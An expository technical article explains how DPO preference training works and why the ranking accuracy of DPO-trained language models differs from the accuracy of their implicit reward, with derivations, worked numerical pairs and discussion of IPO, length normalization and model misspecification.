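# How well DPO-trained language models rank preferred responses, and how well their implicit reward generalizes

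## How DPO works and what its accuracy measures

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the one a rater preferred. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

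*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) found that most preference-tuned models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) found that the scoring function built into a DPO-trained model handles unfamiliar data less well than a separately trained one. These findings are puzzling because the mathematics behind DPO suggests that the trained model should favour preferred responses over rejected ones and that it contains a usable scoring function. Part of the explanation is that several different quantities are called accuracy, and the DPO loss acts directly on only one of them.

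### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It produces a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<k}$ denotes the tokens before the $k$-th. These products are tiny, so researchers use their logarithms, which are sums of negative numbers. A response with log-probability −100 is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as one with −120. Each token adds a negative term, so long responses tend to have lower totals than short ones, regardless of quality.

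Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train it to imitate example responses so that it answers a request instead of continuing the text. Some developers use third-party instruction data for this step, while others use the preferred responses from the preference dataset. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The copy that preference training updates is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights.

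A *preference pair* $(x, y_w, y_l)$ consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the original RLHF procedure, both responses come from the reference model and human raters compare them. Raters disagree, so ideally a dataset would record what share of them preferred each response. Chen and colleagues note that the great majority of datasets use a single rater or release only the aggregate verdict, so readers can rarely tell from a label whether the preference was nearly unanimous or almost evenly split.

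To get from verdicts to scores, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

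Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-unit difference raises that to 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

An *explicit reward model* estimates the hidden reward with a network built for that purpose. It is a language model with an added linear layer whose output is a single number. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the reward is $r(x,y)=\langle \mathbf{u},\mathbf{h}_{x,y}\rangle$, where $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$ is the vector of internal activations that the network computes for the prompt and response together, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of learned weights. Training adjusts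 both the network and $\mathbf{u}$ to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the preference pairs. The second stage of RLHF then looks for a policy that earns high reward while staying near the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

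The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy could learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

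Developers typically pursue this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that must sample new responses from the policy throughout training. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), using PPO in practice means guarding against exploitation of the reward model, reducing variance, controlling response length, tuning sensitive settings, and using a lot of computation. DPO removes this second stage of training.

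### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation begins by solving the RLHF objective exactly. Fix a prompt and a reward function, and define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$, known as the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

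$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression for $r$ reduces the RLHF objective to $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential function of the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Even the best policy still depends on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the probabilities the reference model assigned before training.

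As a recipe this optimum is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The move that makes DPO work is to read the equation in the other direction, as a statement about the reward. It splits the reward into a log-ratio of two probabilities, which anyone with the two models can compute, and a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for each, and it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other:

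$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown optimum. Beta times the log-ratio of policy to reference is then the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

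Inserting the difference between two such rewards into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

For each preference pair, DPO computes the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the frozen reference model. It then updates the policy by gradient descent, without sampling new responses.

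The difference inside the sigmoid is the *reward margin*. Because the implicit reward is computed directly from the policy's own probabilities, a language model trained with DPO is also a reward model, hence the original paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Razin and colleagues stress that implicit and explicit reward models can share the same data, loss and initial language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

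The cancellation leaves only the difference between two log-ratios in the loss, so the loss does not fix the level of either. The loss can therefore fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. Because probabilities must sum to one, any probability the pair loses goes to other responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with three responses, of which the training data compare only two. The unnormalized likelihoods of those two fall while that of the third stays the same, so after rescaling the third has gained probability even though no comparison favoured it.

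### What the derivation takes for granted

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF is a theorem, and it holds under conditions that real training meets to very different degrees.

The easiest condition to satisfy is that the coefficient $\beta$ must be greater than zero, and so must the reference probability of every response, since otherwise the log-ratio is undefined. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states this as a requirement that both policies have full support. Language models meet it because they compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero.

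The Bradley-Terry model makes a stronger assumption, that every response to a prompt can be placed on a single scale. Such a scale cannot represent a cycle in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model also ties the strength of each preference to a difference in rewards. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes identity preference optimization (IPO) as a variant that avoids DPO's assumption that pointwise rewards can replace pairwise preferences.

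DPO's least realistic assumption is that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses, as if it were a table with a separately adjustable entry for each prompt and response. Gopalan and colleagues call this the tabular assumption. The policy can be trained to match the closed-form optimum only if this assumption holds. A transformer has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. They prove that minimizing the DPO loss then amounts to finding the reward function closest to the true reward among those the model can express, where closeness depends on how often each kind of comparison occurs in the data. DPO therefore recovers the true reward if the model can express it, but otherwise the reward it learns depends on which pairs are in the data.

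Their smallest example has three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it cannot raise the probability of $a_1$ without lowering that of $a_2$. It starts at $\theta=0$, where the probabilities are equal. Suppose nearly all comparisons in the data are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. Since $a_1$ usually wins, DPO increases $\theta$, which lowers the probability of $a_2$, the best response. At $\theta=0.1$, the three probabilities are about 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average reward has fallen from 2.00 to 1.97. This happens even with unlimited data and no mislabelling beyond what the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the derivation of DPO does not guarantee that training will increase the average reward. However, the example uses a one-parameter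 policy, deliberately lopsided data and a large $\beta$ that keeps the policy near its start, so we can't infer from it how often anything similar happens in a model with billions of parameters.

Finally, the theorem describes the minimum of the loss computed on the true preference proportions, but actual training uses a finite sample of preference judgments, often one per pair, and stops after one or a few epochs.

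### Three accuracies

*Ranking accuracy* is a property of the policy. Chen and colleagues define it as the share of preference pairs for which

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The comparison tests whether the trained model assigns the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one, and it does not use the reference model. The same test applies to any language model, including one trained by RLHF or one with no preference training.

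The *reward accuracy* of the implicit reward is the share of pairs for which

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)>\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

DPO's accuracy metric counts a pair as correct if training has multiplied the probability of the chosen response by a larger factor than that of the rejected response. This can happen even if both probabilities have fallen or the rejected response is still more likely.

An explicit reward model also has a reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, reports this kind of accuracy for both explicit and implicit rewards, so the two can be compared. In a system trained by RLHF, the reward model and the final policy are separate networks, so high reward accuracy in the first does not guarantee high ranking accuracy in the policy.

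The DPO loss directly improves reward accuracy. On a single pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin, and it is below $\log 2\approx 0.693$ exactly when the margin is positive, meaning the implicit reward orders the pair correctly. The average loss over many pairs is less informative because it can also fall when margins widen on pairs that were already in order. The policy's own ranking also becomes correct below a threshold loss, but Chen and colleagues prove that this threshold varies by pair, depending on how strongly the reference model favoured one response over the other. Their statement that DPO "directly optimizes for ranking accuracy" is imprecise by their own definitions. The result they offer in support covers pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, and they call its conditions very stringent.

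Although the DPO loss targets something else, the paper measures ranking accuracy because users receive text sampled from $\pi_\theta$, not from the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A model can have an excellent implicit reward and still be far more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one, and this is visible only in the policy's probabilities. The paper presents ranking accuracy as a way to study what preference training does, and explicitly warns that it does not advocate it as a measure of model quality.

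The measures are easy to confuse because software and papers use similar words for them. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) logs a metric called "dpo_pair_accuracy" during training and computes it from implicit rewards, so a rise in this metric does not necessarily mean that the policy's ranking has improved. The opposite confusion can arise when the reference model is unavailable. *Reward Auditor* (2025) then sets the reference probability to 1, which reduces the implicit reward to $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and makes the model's "reward accuracy" the same as its ranking accuracy.

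Definitions of accuracy also differ in how they count ties. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct, Razin and colleagues count it as half correct, and the textbook code counts it as wrong. This usually matters little, but at the first step of DPO training the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair is a tie. Reward accuracy then starts at 50% if ties count as half and at 0% if they count as wrong. Ranking accuracy starts at the reference model's ranking accuracy.

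### Length normalization

Because each token lowers a response's total log-probability, ranking accuracy is harsh on pairs in which the chosen response is the longer one, and in preference data it usually is. The common remedy divides by the number of tokens. *Length-normalized ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher average log-probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

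Researchers disagree about which version matters more. Meng and colleagues favor the length-normalized average because it approximates the quantity that guides generation and is already commonly used in multiple-choice evaluation and beam search (a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations and compares them). Chen and colleagues report both versions but doubt that the average means much in practice, since it is unclear how one would sample from a length-normalized distribution. They are right about ordinary sampling, where drawing tokens one by one produces a response with its total probability, not divided by length. Still, it is best to read the two figures together, because a good answer can have a low total just for being long, and a reader who sees only the total may mistake this effect of length for a failure to learn preferences.

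Even after normalizing for length, the policy's ranking often disagrees with the implicit reward. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. In almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability. Unfamiliar data cannot explain the mismatch, because the model had trained on these pairs. Their alternative method, SimPO, uses the average log-probability itself as the training reward, with no reference model, so the two orderings agree by construction.

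### A worked pair

Suppose the chosen response has 60 tokens and the rejected one 40. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −100. After some DPO training with $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives them −118 and −108.

| Quantity | Chosen | Rejected | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −120 | −100 | Rejected |
| Policy log-probability | −118 | −108 | Rejected |
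| Policy log-probability per token | −1.97 | −2.70 | Chosen |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.8 | Chosen |

The chosen response has gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one has lost 8. Multiplying these changes by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.8, so the reward margin is 1.0. Before training, the margin was zero and the loss was $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. The loss is now $-\log\sigma(1.0)=0.313$. The implicit reward orders the pair correctly, and under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin corresponds to a 73% probability that a rater would prefer the chosen response.

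The policy nevertheless ranks the pair wrongly. Before training, the rejected response was about 485 million times as likely as the chosen one. Training has cut that factor to about 22,000, but this has no effect on ranking accuracy because the rejected response is still more likely.

The policy's average log-probability per token is −1.97 for the preferred response and −2.70 for the rejected one, so it ranks the pair correctly by this measure. Training did not produce this ordering, because the reference model already had it, with averages of −2.00 and −2.50. Length-normalized ranking accuracy would therefore count the pair as correct both before and after training.

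The loss would be the same if the policy had ended at −125 and −115. Both log-probabilities would then have fallen from their reference values, by 5 and 15, and the margin would still be 1.0. The measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response in a second pair −90 and the rejected one −110, and training moves them to −95 and −112. The policy still ranks the pair correctly, but the chosen response has fallen by 5 and the rejected one by only 2, so the margin is −0.3 and the loss has risen to 0.854. This pair counts as correct in ranking accuracy but incorrect in reward accuracy.

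## What the mathematics of DPO predicts about ranking

In the worked pair, the reference model gave the rejected response a lead of 20 in log-probability. Some DPO training cut that lead to 10, so the policy still ranked the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues derived the policy that perfect training would produce, and even that policy ranks some pairs wrongly, so stopping training too early cannot explain every ranking error.

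Their results use two quantities. The reference log-ratio

$$c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

is the rejected response's lead under the reference model. It is positive when the reference ranks the pair wrongly, and its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. The other quantity, $\alpha$, is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response.

### Where perfect training ends

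Suppose the training data record the true share $\alpha$ for a pair, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy minimizes the DPO loss on that pair exactly. Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues gives the resulting policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The proof is short. A share $\alpha$ of the verdicts favours $y_w$ and the rest favour $y_l$, so the expected loss at reward margin $m$ is

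$$-\alpha\log\sigma(m)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m)-\alpha$, which is zero when $\sigma(m)=\alpha$, that is, when $m=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. At the optimum the margin therefore equals the log-odds of the raters' preference. By definition, the margin is also $\beta$ times the sum of the policy's own log-ratio and $c$. Equating the two and solving for the policy gives

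$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-c$$

and exponentiating both sides gives the theorem. RLHF leads to the same place, because its optimal policy changes the ratio of two responses by a factor of $\exp((r_w-r_l)/\beta)$, and under Bradley-Terry the reward difference is again the log-odds. Chen and colleagues note that the formula also follows easily from earlier work.

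On a log scale, perfect training therefore adds a shift to the reference model's preference. The shift depends on $\beta$ and on how strongly the raters agree, but not on $c$, so a pair that the reference model ranks very badly gets no extra correction.

In the worked pair, $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$. If three of four raters prefer the chosen response, the odds are 3 to 1 and the shift is $\ln 3/0.1$, about 11 nats. The rejected response is still 9 nats ahead, or about 8,200 times as likely as the chosen one. The partly trained policy had already shifted by 10 of those 11 nats, so more training would have changed little. With $\beta=0.05$, the shift doubles to about 22 nats, and the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly, with the chosen response about seven times as likely as the rejected one.

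The optimum ranks a pair correctly when the shift exceeds $c$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\alpha>\sigma(\beta c)$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, at least 88% of raters have to agree before even a perfect policy changes its mind. Averaging over a dataset gives the *idealized ranking accuracy*:

$$\mathcal{R}^*=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}>1\right]\right]$$

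where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Anyone with the reference model's probabilities, a value of $\beta$ and the individual votes can compute it without training anything.

The shift grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the idealized accuracy approaches 100% if every pair has a majority. Increasing $\beta$ shrinks the shift toward zero, and the idealized accuracy falls toward the reference model's ranking accuracy. At $\beta=10$, the largest value Chen and colleagues tried, a 3-to-1 vote shifts a pair by 0.11 nats, so the ideal policy should rank nearly every such pair as its reference does.

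An idealized accuracy below 100% therefore doesn't mean that DPO has malfunctioned. The KL penalty makes the policy keep the reference model's ranking unless the raters' evidence outweighs it, much as a Bayesian keeps a strong prior when the data are weak. But the reference model's "prior" on a pair mostly reflects how probable the text is, which depends partly on length and phrasing that may have nothing to do with quality.

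### How low the loss must fall

Nobody trains to the exact optimum, so it helps to know what a given loss implies about a ranking. The policy ranks a pair correctly when its log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$ is at least zero. The margin is $\beta$ times the sum of that log-ratio and $c$, so the ranking is correct exactly when the margin is at least $\beta c$. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ falls as the margin rises, which yields Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues: the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

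$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Before training, every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. At $\beta=0.1$ the thresholds are as follows.

| Reference log-ratio $c$ | Margin needed | Highest loss with a correct ranking | Rater share at which the optimum reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | any majority |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 73% |
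| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

For positive $c$, the loss threshold is minus the logarithm of the rater share beside it, so the two theorems impose the same requirement, one on the loss and the other on the rater share. In the worked pair, training had reduced the loss to 0.313, which would have been just enough for $c=10$, but $c=20$ requires 0.127. If three of four raters prefer the chosen response, the optimal policy's loss on the chosen label is $-\log 0.75$, or 0.288, so even perfect training would not reduce the loss to 0.127.

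Chen and colleagues call this dependence on the reference model "highly ill-conditioned", because the loss flattens as the margin grows. At margin $m$ its slope has size $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. By the time a pair with $c=50$ is about to flip, the slope for that pair is about 75 times smaller than it was at the start, and pairs with smaller margins dominate the gradient.

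They also describe such ranking errors as mild. The loss required for $c=10$ is not extreme, but whether 20 or 50 nats is mild depends on the length of the responses. If two 100-token responses differ by 0.2 nats per token, their totals differ by 20 nats. A small preference for one style of wording, repeated at every token, is therefore enough to make a long pair's ranking too hard for DPO to correct.

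Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the permitted loss for $c=20$ from 0.127 to 0.313, but the policy's log-ratio still has to move by 20 nats. Each nat of movement now adds only half as much to the margin, so the loss keeps driving this movement for longer.

Pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly are easy for the policy to rank correctly. Chen and colleagues offer a "sanity check" proposition that covers only these pairs. If the DPO loss on such a pair is at most 0.6, the policy ranks it correctly too. The threshold for such a pair is at least 0.693 because $c$ is zero or negative, and 0.6 is just a convenient number below that. The loss can even rise during training without making the ranking wrong. In the second example pair, which started with $c=-20$, the loss rose to 0.854, but the ranking stayed correct because the threshold was 2.127.

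A low average loss may guarantee little about ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that Markov's inequality extends their results from single pairs to datasets, because the share of pairs whose loss exceeds some level is at most the average loss divided by that level. The implicit reward misorders or ties a pair only if the loss on that pair is at least 0.693. With an average loss of 0.1, this can happen on at most 14% of pairs, so reward accuracy is at least 86%. If every pair had $c=20$, the policy could misrank any pair with a loss above 0.127. The bound would then allow up to 79% of pairs to be misranked, so the same average loss would guarantee a ranking accuracy of only 21%.

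### IPO's fixed target

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

In IPO, $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, while IPO's is lowest at a specific margin. At zero loss, the policy's log-ratio is exactly $1/(2\tau)$ nats higher than the reference model's, so it equals $1/(2\tau)-c$. Chen and colleagues prove that if $c$ exceeds $1/(2\tau)$, zero IPO loss implies a wrong ranking. Otherwise, a loss of at most $(1/(2\tau)-c)^2$ guarantees a correct one. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is 5 nats, so training the worked pair to zero loss would still leave the rejected response favored by 15 nats. Correcting the ranking would require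 a $\tau$ of 0.025 or less.

Disagreement among raters makes the target harder to reach. Minimizing the squared loss over mixed verdicts gives a shift of $(2\alpha-1)/(2\tau)$, so a 3-to-1 vote produces only half the shift of a unanimous one. The worked pair would then need $\tau\le 0.0125$. At a coefficient of 0.1, a 3-to-1 vote shifts a pair by 2.5 nats under IPO and by 11 under DPO.

Chen and colleagues suggest either using one target large enough to overcome the reference model's bias on every pair or setting a separate target for each pair from its $c$. A larger target for every pair also moves the policy further on pairs that needed no correction. IPO was designed to limit this movement, because DPO sets no limit on it when the labels record no disagreement.

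### Single verdicts and known proportions

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the true $\alpha$ is available, but most datasets have only one preference label per pair. If we treat that label as certain, $\alpha=1$, and the log-odds and the optimal shift are both infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that the reward difference then has to go to infinity, the policy's probability for the rejected response has to go to zero relative to the chosen one, and the policy overfits regardless of the strength of the KL penalty.

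Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO in 2023, saw this as a general weakness of DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts their argument that a separately learned reward function is an important source of regularization. Without one, DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO's squared loss penalizes log-ratios that move far from the reference model's, even when every label is unanimous.

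An optimum computed from true rater shares misranks some pairs, while one computed from single verdicts misranks none, provided that the verdicts do not contradict each other and the model is flexible enough. This is because an infinite shift overcomes any finite $c$. Overfitting in Azar's sense would thus produce perfect ranking accuracy on the training pairs. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two cases, because a single vote for a response is a poor estimate of $\alpha$, which more votes would improve.

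Released models are far from either optimum, with ranking accuracies 19 to 59 percentage points below the median idealized figure. Practitioners usually stop training long before the loss approaches zero, and Chen and colleagues conclude that training actually ends far from its theoretical endpoint. The formula therefore gives an upper limit set by the objective and does not predict the accuracy a training run will reach.

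The ceiling set by idealized accuracy is also uncertain when each pair has few votes. Chen and colleagues used a dataset with four votes per pair and, when all four agreed, assigned the rejected response a share of 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. At $\beta=0.1$, that choice produces a shift of 69 nats, three times what is needed to correct the ranking of the worked pair. A more cautious estimate adds one imaginary vote to each side, which turns 4–0 into 5–1. The shift is then only 16 nats, and the ranking stays wrong. Four votes are too few to determine which estimate is better, so for strongly misranked pairs, idealized accuracy depends partly on a constant that the researchers had to choose.

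### Many pairs and one model

The theorems treat each pair separately, but a model has to fit all of its training pairs at once. A model with unlimited flexibility can do this when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the optimal shift for each pair is then the difference between the two responses' rewards divided by $\beta$, and such differences are always consistent with one another.

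No policy can rank every pair correctly when preferences are cyclic. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Applied to each pair separately, Theorem 3.1 gives a shift of $\ln 2/\beta$, but the shifts around a closed loop must sum to zero. A policy orders responses by probability, so it can rank at most two of the three pairs correctly, even though the idealized accuracy may count all three as achievable.

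Pairwise training also leaves much of the policy undetermined, because the DPO and IPO losses control only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses (*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, 2023). *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a counterexample for IPO with three responses, two of which raters compared. The optimum fixes the ratio between those two, but the third can take any share of the probability, and the divergence from the reference model can become infinite. The ranking of the compared pair is unaffected because it depends only on the ratio, but a policy can satisfy every prediction in Theorem 3.1 and still mostly generate responses that no rater has seen.

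Limited capacity is a more serious objection, because it can spoil the rankings themselves. In the result of Gopalan and colleagues on such models, the implicit reward that DPO selects from the expressible set $\mathcal{R}$ is the solution of

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{a,a'}n_{a,a'}\,d_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{r^*}(a\succ a')\,\|\,P_{r}(a\succ a')\big)$$

Here $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $a$ and $a'$, $P_r$ is the Bradley-Terry preference probability under reward $r$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between two such probabilities.

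In their three-response example, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives all three the same probability, so $c=0$ for every pair, the policy's order matches the implicit reward's, and Theorem 3.1 would predict perfect ranking. But the policy has only one parameter, which can raise the probability of $a_1$ only by lowering that of $a_2$. When nearly all comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$, the implicit rewards end up near 1, −1 and 0. These imply that 88% of raters prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$, while the true share is 27%.

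The same reward is almost exactly right on the comparisons that dominate the data, so ranking accuracy on a sample of the training pairs would be close to 100%, with errors only on pairs that were rare in training. If all three comparisons are equally common, the formula gives $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ rewards of about −0.43, 0.43 and 0. The policy then correctly puts $a_2$ first but misranks $a_1$ and $a_3$. No parameter value ranks more than two of the three pairs correctly, because the policy can produce only the order $a_1,a_3,a_2$ and its reverse. RLHF with an accurate reward model would also choose the reverse order, regardless of which comparisons raters made.

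The misspecification argument explains errors on neglected comparisons more readily than errors on the training pairs. It assumes exact minimization and unlimited data, so the failure it describes cannot come from poor optimization or noise.

Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about the size of the effect in a real language model. They tested AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds an adjustable correction to the reward of each training response, so that the policy does not have to account for the whole preference by itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and checked whether it scored chosen responses above rejected ones on RewardBench 2. DPO improved accuracy by 14% relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO improved it by 32%. We would expect this result if misspecification matters at this scale, but the extra variables also change the course of training and could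 help for other reasons.

### Whether a low loss guarantees the right order

Every result so far assumes that lowering the loss brings the ranking closer to the right order, at least for the implicit reward. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask whether this assumption is justified for the kinds of functions that neural networks compute. They use "ranking" to mean the order that a scoring function gives to responses, and that function may be an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward. Their theorems therefore concern reward accuracy, and the policy's ranking needs a separate argument.

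The logistic loss in DPO is a *surrogate*, a smooth stand-in for the ranking error, which is the share of misordered pairs. A surrogate is consistent for a class of scoring functions if approaching the lowest loss in the class also means approaching the lowest achievable error. Mohri and Zhong prove that no such guarantee exists under three assumptions. The first is that, for any pair, some function in the class orders it correctly. The second is that the class contains the function that scores everything zero. The third is that, for any threshold, however small, there is some pair of responses whose scores no function in the class can separate by that much. They call this third property equicontinuity and note that their version is weaker than the usual one.

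One pair of responses is enough for the proof. Suppose that every function in the class separates two near-synonyms by less than 0.01, and that raters always prefer the second. The lowest loss any function in the class could achieve is then about 0.688. The zero function, which in DPO corresponds to the policy before any training, has a loss of 0.693, within 0.005 of the best. But it scores the two responses equally, and the paper resolves ties in favour of the response listed first, so its error is 100%.

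The paper's abstract says that minimizing the surrogate loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The proof does not support this, because the loss it considers is close to the lowest achievable value, which is itself near 0.69. If the loss does approach zero, the pairs must be ordered correctly, since every misordered or tied pair adds at least 0.693 to the total. The same bound gave 86% reward accuracy at an average loss of 0.1, and Mohri and Zhong use a similar inequality later in the paper. Their proof shows only that a loss close to the lowest achievable value does not limit the ranking error if some pairs are almost impossible for the model to tell apart.

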